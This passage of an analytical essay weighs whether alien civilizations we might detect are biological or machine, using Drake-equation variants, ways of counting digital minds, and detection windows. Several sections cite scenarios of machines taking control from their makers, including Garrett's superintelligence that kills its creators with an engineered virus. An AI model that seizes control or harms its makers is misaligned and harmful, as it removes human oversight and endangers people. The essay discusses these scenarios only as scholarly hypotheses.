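If other civilizations' machines last equally long, the biological share cannot be smaller than the share of civilizations that stay biological for the whole period. Dick's figure therefore requires that fewer than one civilization in a million stay biological that long. How plausible that is depends heavily on the end point. If human-level AI ends the biological phase, a civilization that stays biological would have to last a billion years without ever building a machine as capable as its members. If loss of control ends it, the civilization can build any machine as long as it stays in charge. If full replacement ends it, the civilization still counts as biological as long as one community of biological beings survives.

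Dick would answer that any society that refuses to improve its intelligence falls behind its competitors. That is a reason to expect few exceptions under the first standard, but a weaker one under the other two, because a society can have very capable machines and still be biological.

### Spreading through the Galaxy

The formula also counts each civilization once, however many worlds it occupies. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* shows how much can depend on this. It runs two versions of the Drake equation many times with randomly chosen values, one for biological intelligence and one for AI. The AI version has an extra factor, similar to q, for the chance that a species builds an AI that can communicate between stars. In the base case, the median number of intelligences in the Galaxy is 0.46 for biological intelligence and 0.68 for AI, because AI's longer lifetime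 roughly makes up for the extra factor.

Yet the paper concludes that AI probably dominates the Galaxy, even in a scenario where biological intelligences live much longer and are about a hundred times as numerous. In that scenario, AI dominates in 48% of the runs and biological intelligence in 29%. This is because the paper counts the whole Galaxy as AI-dominated if a run produces at least one AI, on the assumption that machines spread much faster than living things.

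*The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for that assumption. It points out that the Solar System has one planet with an obvious biosphere but four with potentially detectable technology, because people have sent probes to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. In extreme cases, it says, the spread of technology could make the usual estimate of the number of sites with technology too low by a factor of about ten billion. But those probes belong to a biological species. Fast-spreading machines show that a civilization is postbiological only if they outnumber their makers or their makers have lost control of them.

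### Counting minds when both kinds coexist

In the ratio B/(qM), every civilization is in either the biological phase or the machine phase. Suppose that eight billion people and 800 billion machine minds share a planet for a million years. This civilization is in the machine phase throughout if the end point is human-level AI, but in the biological phase throughout if the end point is full replacement. If we count it in both phases, the shares of civilizations in each phase add up to more than 100%.

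Counting minds avoids the problem, because each mind can be in one group even if the civilization can't. Let P be the average number of minds of each kind and T the number of years for which that kind exists. The biological share of all the years that minds live through is

$$\frac{P_b T_b}{P_b T_b + P_m T_m}$$

and the two periods can overlap. On the planet in the example, the share is 8/808, or about 1%. If the same people lived with only a million machine minds, it would be more than 99.9%, even if those machines governed the planet.

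*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that a randomly chosen observer in a large universe might well be artificial. This depends on machines outlasting their makers or expanding into places their makers can't reach. It also requires machines to be observers, which an unconscious machine might not be.

The difficulty is deciding what to count. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers counting individuals, the amount of computation, capacity for welfare, or effect on society. Individuals are hard to count because one AI model running on one group of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred minds in that case, because he counts relationships as the users see them.

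Shiller's estimate based on likely uses gives a median of about 870 million digital minds in 2045, about 11% of today's human population. The upper end of his range is about 63 billion, nearly eight times that population. Digital minds might therefore be a small minority or a large majority in 2045. He also expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week. If all 870 million were active for that long, their total active time would equal the waking time of about 47 million people, so they would be a much smaller minority by thinking time than by number.

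In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) struggled to find a suitable rule for telling one digital mind (a computer system with subjective experience) from another, and they did not include one in their survey of 67 experts. They asked instead about the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds. The median answer was that this would match the capacity of a billion people within five years of the first digital mind, assuming that machine learning produces that mind by 2040. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably contained too many people who take digital minds seriously. Even so, digital minds could become a majority by welfare capacity much earlier or later than they become a majority by number.

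### Which end point answers which question

Suppose a radio telescope picks up a message from another star. The people who study it will have several questions, and each question requires a different end point.

**Who decided what the message would say?** This depends on who has control. The probes Frank Tipler imagined, for example, are as intelligent as people but obey a biological species. A message from one of them would come from a machine but express the wishes of living beings. If a civilization has human-level AI, we can conclude only that a machine could have written the message without help.

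**What are most of the minds there?** To answer this, we need to know when machines became the majority, and we have to decide how to count minds. Even then, we may not know who sent the message. Dick suggests that machines might be more interested in receiving signals from biological beings than in sending any. If he is right, biological civilizations could send most of the messages even if most minds in the universe are machines.

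**How capable is the mind we would be dealing with?** Superintelligence is the relevant end point. The answer matters to anyone writing a reply, because a superintelligence might easily understand a clumsy message and would be very hard to deceive. A biological mind could also be superintelligent, so we would still not know whether the mind is biological.

**Are any biological aliens left?** Only full replacement settles this, since biological members can survive a loss of control.

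Voros (2014) makes similar distinctions in *Galactic-scale macro-engineering*. His classification of possible contacts treats the aliens' nature (biological, postbiological or hybrid) and their complexity as independent, and lists separately whether they meant to send the signal.

The short-window argument is strongest as an argument about capability. Most forecasts put superintelligence soon after human-level AI, and a civilization that has had radio for a million years has had plenty of time to build it. The claim that any aliens we contact will be machines needs much more support than the claim that they will probably have access to minds far better than ours, which could be true even if biological beings are still in charge.

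### When a civilization becomes undetectable

A civilization can become undetectable while its technology is still active, whether biological beings or machines are in charge. The examples so far have left this out by treating machines as detectable for as long as they are active. Earth is already becoming quieter in some respects. Voros describes how powerful analogue broadcasts, which leaked into space, have given way to weaker digital signals aimed at particular parts of the planet. Garrett's detection window, introduced earlier, allows an estimate of how long technology stays visible. If the top of the window is a million times the bottom, technology crosses it in about 20 doublings, or about 500 years at 25 years per doubling. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, also gives a slower case, in which technology doubles every 100 years and stays visible for about 2,000.

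The width of the band matters much less than the growth rate. If the top were 10<sup>15</sup> times the bottom instead of 10<sup>6</sup> times, each window would be only 2.5 times as long.

Garrett gives each civilization a single growth rate, but AI might change the rate partway through. Suppose a civilization enters the window when it invents radio, and its technology doubles every 25 years until human-level AI arrives 150 years later. By then it has completed six of the 20 doublings. If technology then doubles every year, the other 14 take 14 years. The civilization is detectable for 164 years, however long its machines last afterward, and for 91% of that time it has no human-level AI. A later end point raises the biological share of the window, and any end point after year 164 makes it 100%.

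The growth rates are rough. Garrett bases the slower ones on Buckminster Fuller's estimate of how quickly human knowledge doubles, which is a loose guide to how quickly transmitters go out of use. He also notes that an advanced AI might build stronger radio beacons instead of abandoning radio, which would lengthen the window. But if growth rates vary between civilizations, searches will tend to find the slow growers, because they stay visible longer. The aliens we detect could then be less advanced than most that exist.

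Ćirković had already proposed a "communication window" that opens when a civilization develops the necessary technology. It closes either when the civilization dies out or when it becomes so advanced that we can't reach it. He replaces L in the Drake equation with ξL, where ξ is the fraction of the lifetime that falls within the window. If a civilization lasts a billion years but we could notice its communication for only 1,000 of them, ξ is one in a million. In either case, the window doesn't have to close when biological control or biological minds end.

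In a bleaker scenario, all of these dates fall close together. Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI destroys most civilizations before they can settle other planets, perhaps by escalating a war. He expects this to limit L to 100–200 years. With his optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, N is about 0.01 × L, so only one or two civilizations are detectable in the Galaxy at a time. If the catastrophe also destroys the machines, M is close to zero and nearly every civilization we could detect would be biological.

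It isn't clear why the machines would always die too. Garrett also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with an engineered virus. It would have good reason to keep its own power stations running. The biological phase would then end just as early, but a long machine phase could follow.

Both of Garrett's papers explain why we hear nothing, so we can't use the silence to decide which is right. But they have very different implications for the short-window argument, because the Galaxy may be full of machines in one paper and almost empty of them in the other.

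Signs of technology can also remain detectable after everyone in a civilization is gone. Wright and colleagues suggest that solar collectors on an airless moon might remain recognizable for hundreds of millions of years after their makers died out. Balbi and Ćirković calculate how many signs of technology must have appeared within 1,000 light-years for us to expect to detect one today. The number is ten million if signs last 1,000 years, but only ten if they last a billion years. They conclude that many of the signs we could detect may come from extinct civilizations.

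Not every kind of sign can last that long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) argues that if a sign needs more energy the longer it lasts, long-lived examples should be rarer than short-lived ones. A transmitter needs power and repairs, but an abandoned solar panel doesn't. We could learn little from a relic about whether its makers' civilization later became postbiological. To learn who built it, we would need to know who was in control when it was built, perhaps 100 million years ago.

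### Whether a gradual change has an end point

A civilization probably changes gradually, with no single day separating its biological phase from its machine phase. Choosing an end point can still be useful. People also grow up gradually, but a country can count its adults once it has agreed that adulthood starts at 18. That age is partly arbitrary, but the count is useful as long as everybody knows which age it uses.

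The same approach works here. Garrett treats technology as a quantity that grows continuously, yet his window has a definite length because he states where it starts and stops. Shiller does something similar with the vague idea of a digital mind. He scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, and defines its degree of mindedness as

$$\frac{n^2}{225}$$

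where n is the total score. A system with 10 points gets 44%, about twice as much as one with 7 points. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer can choose a cut-off, say 50%, and then check whether the conclusion changes at 40% or 60%.

When no cut-off seems right, we can report a range. Dick places his transition between 100 and 1,000 years. If every civilization reaches a machine phase that lasts a billion years, the biological share is between one in ten million and one in a million, so machines dominate throughout the range. If half of civilizations reach a machine phase and it lasts 1,000 years, the biological share is between 17% and 67%, so either machines or biological beings could be the majority.
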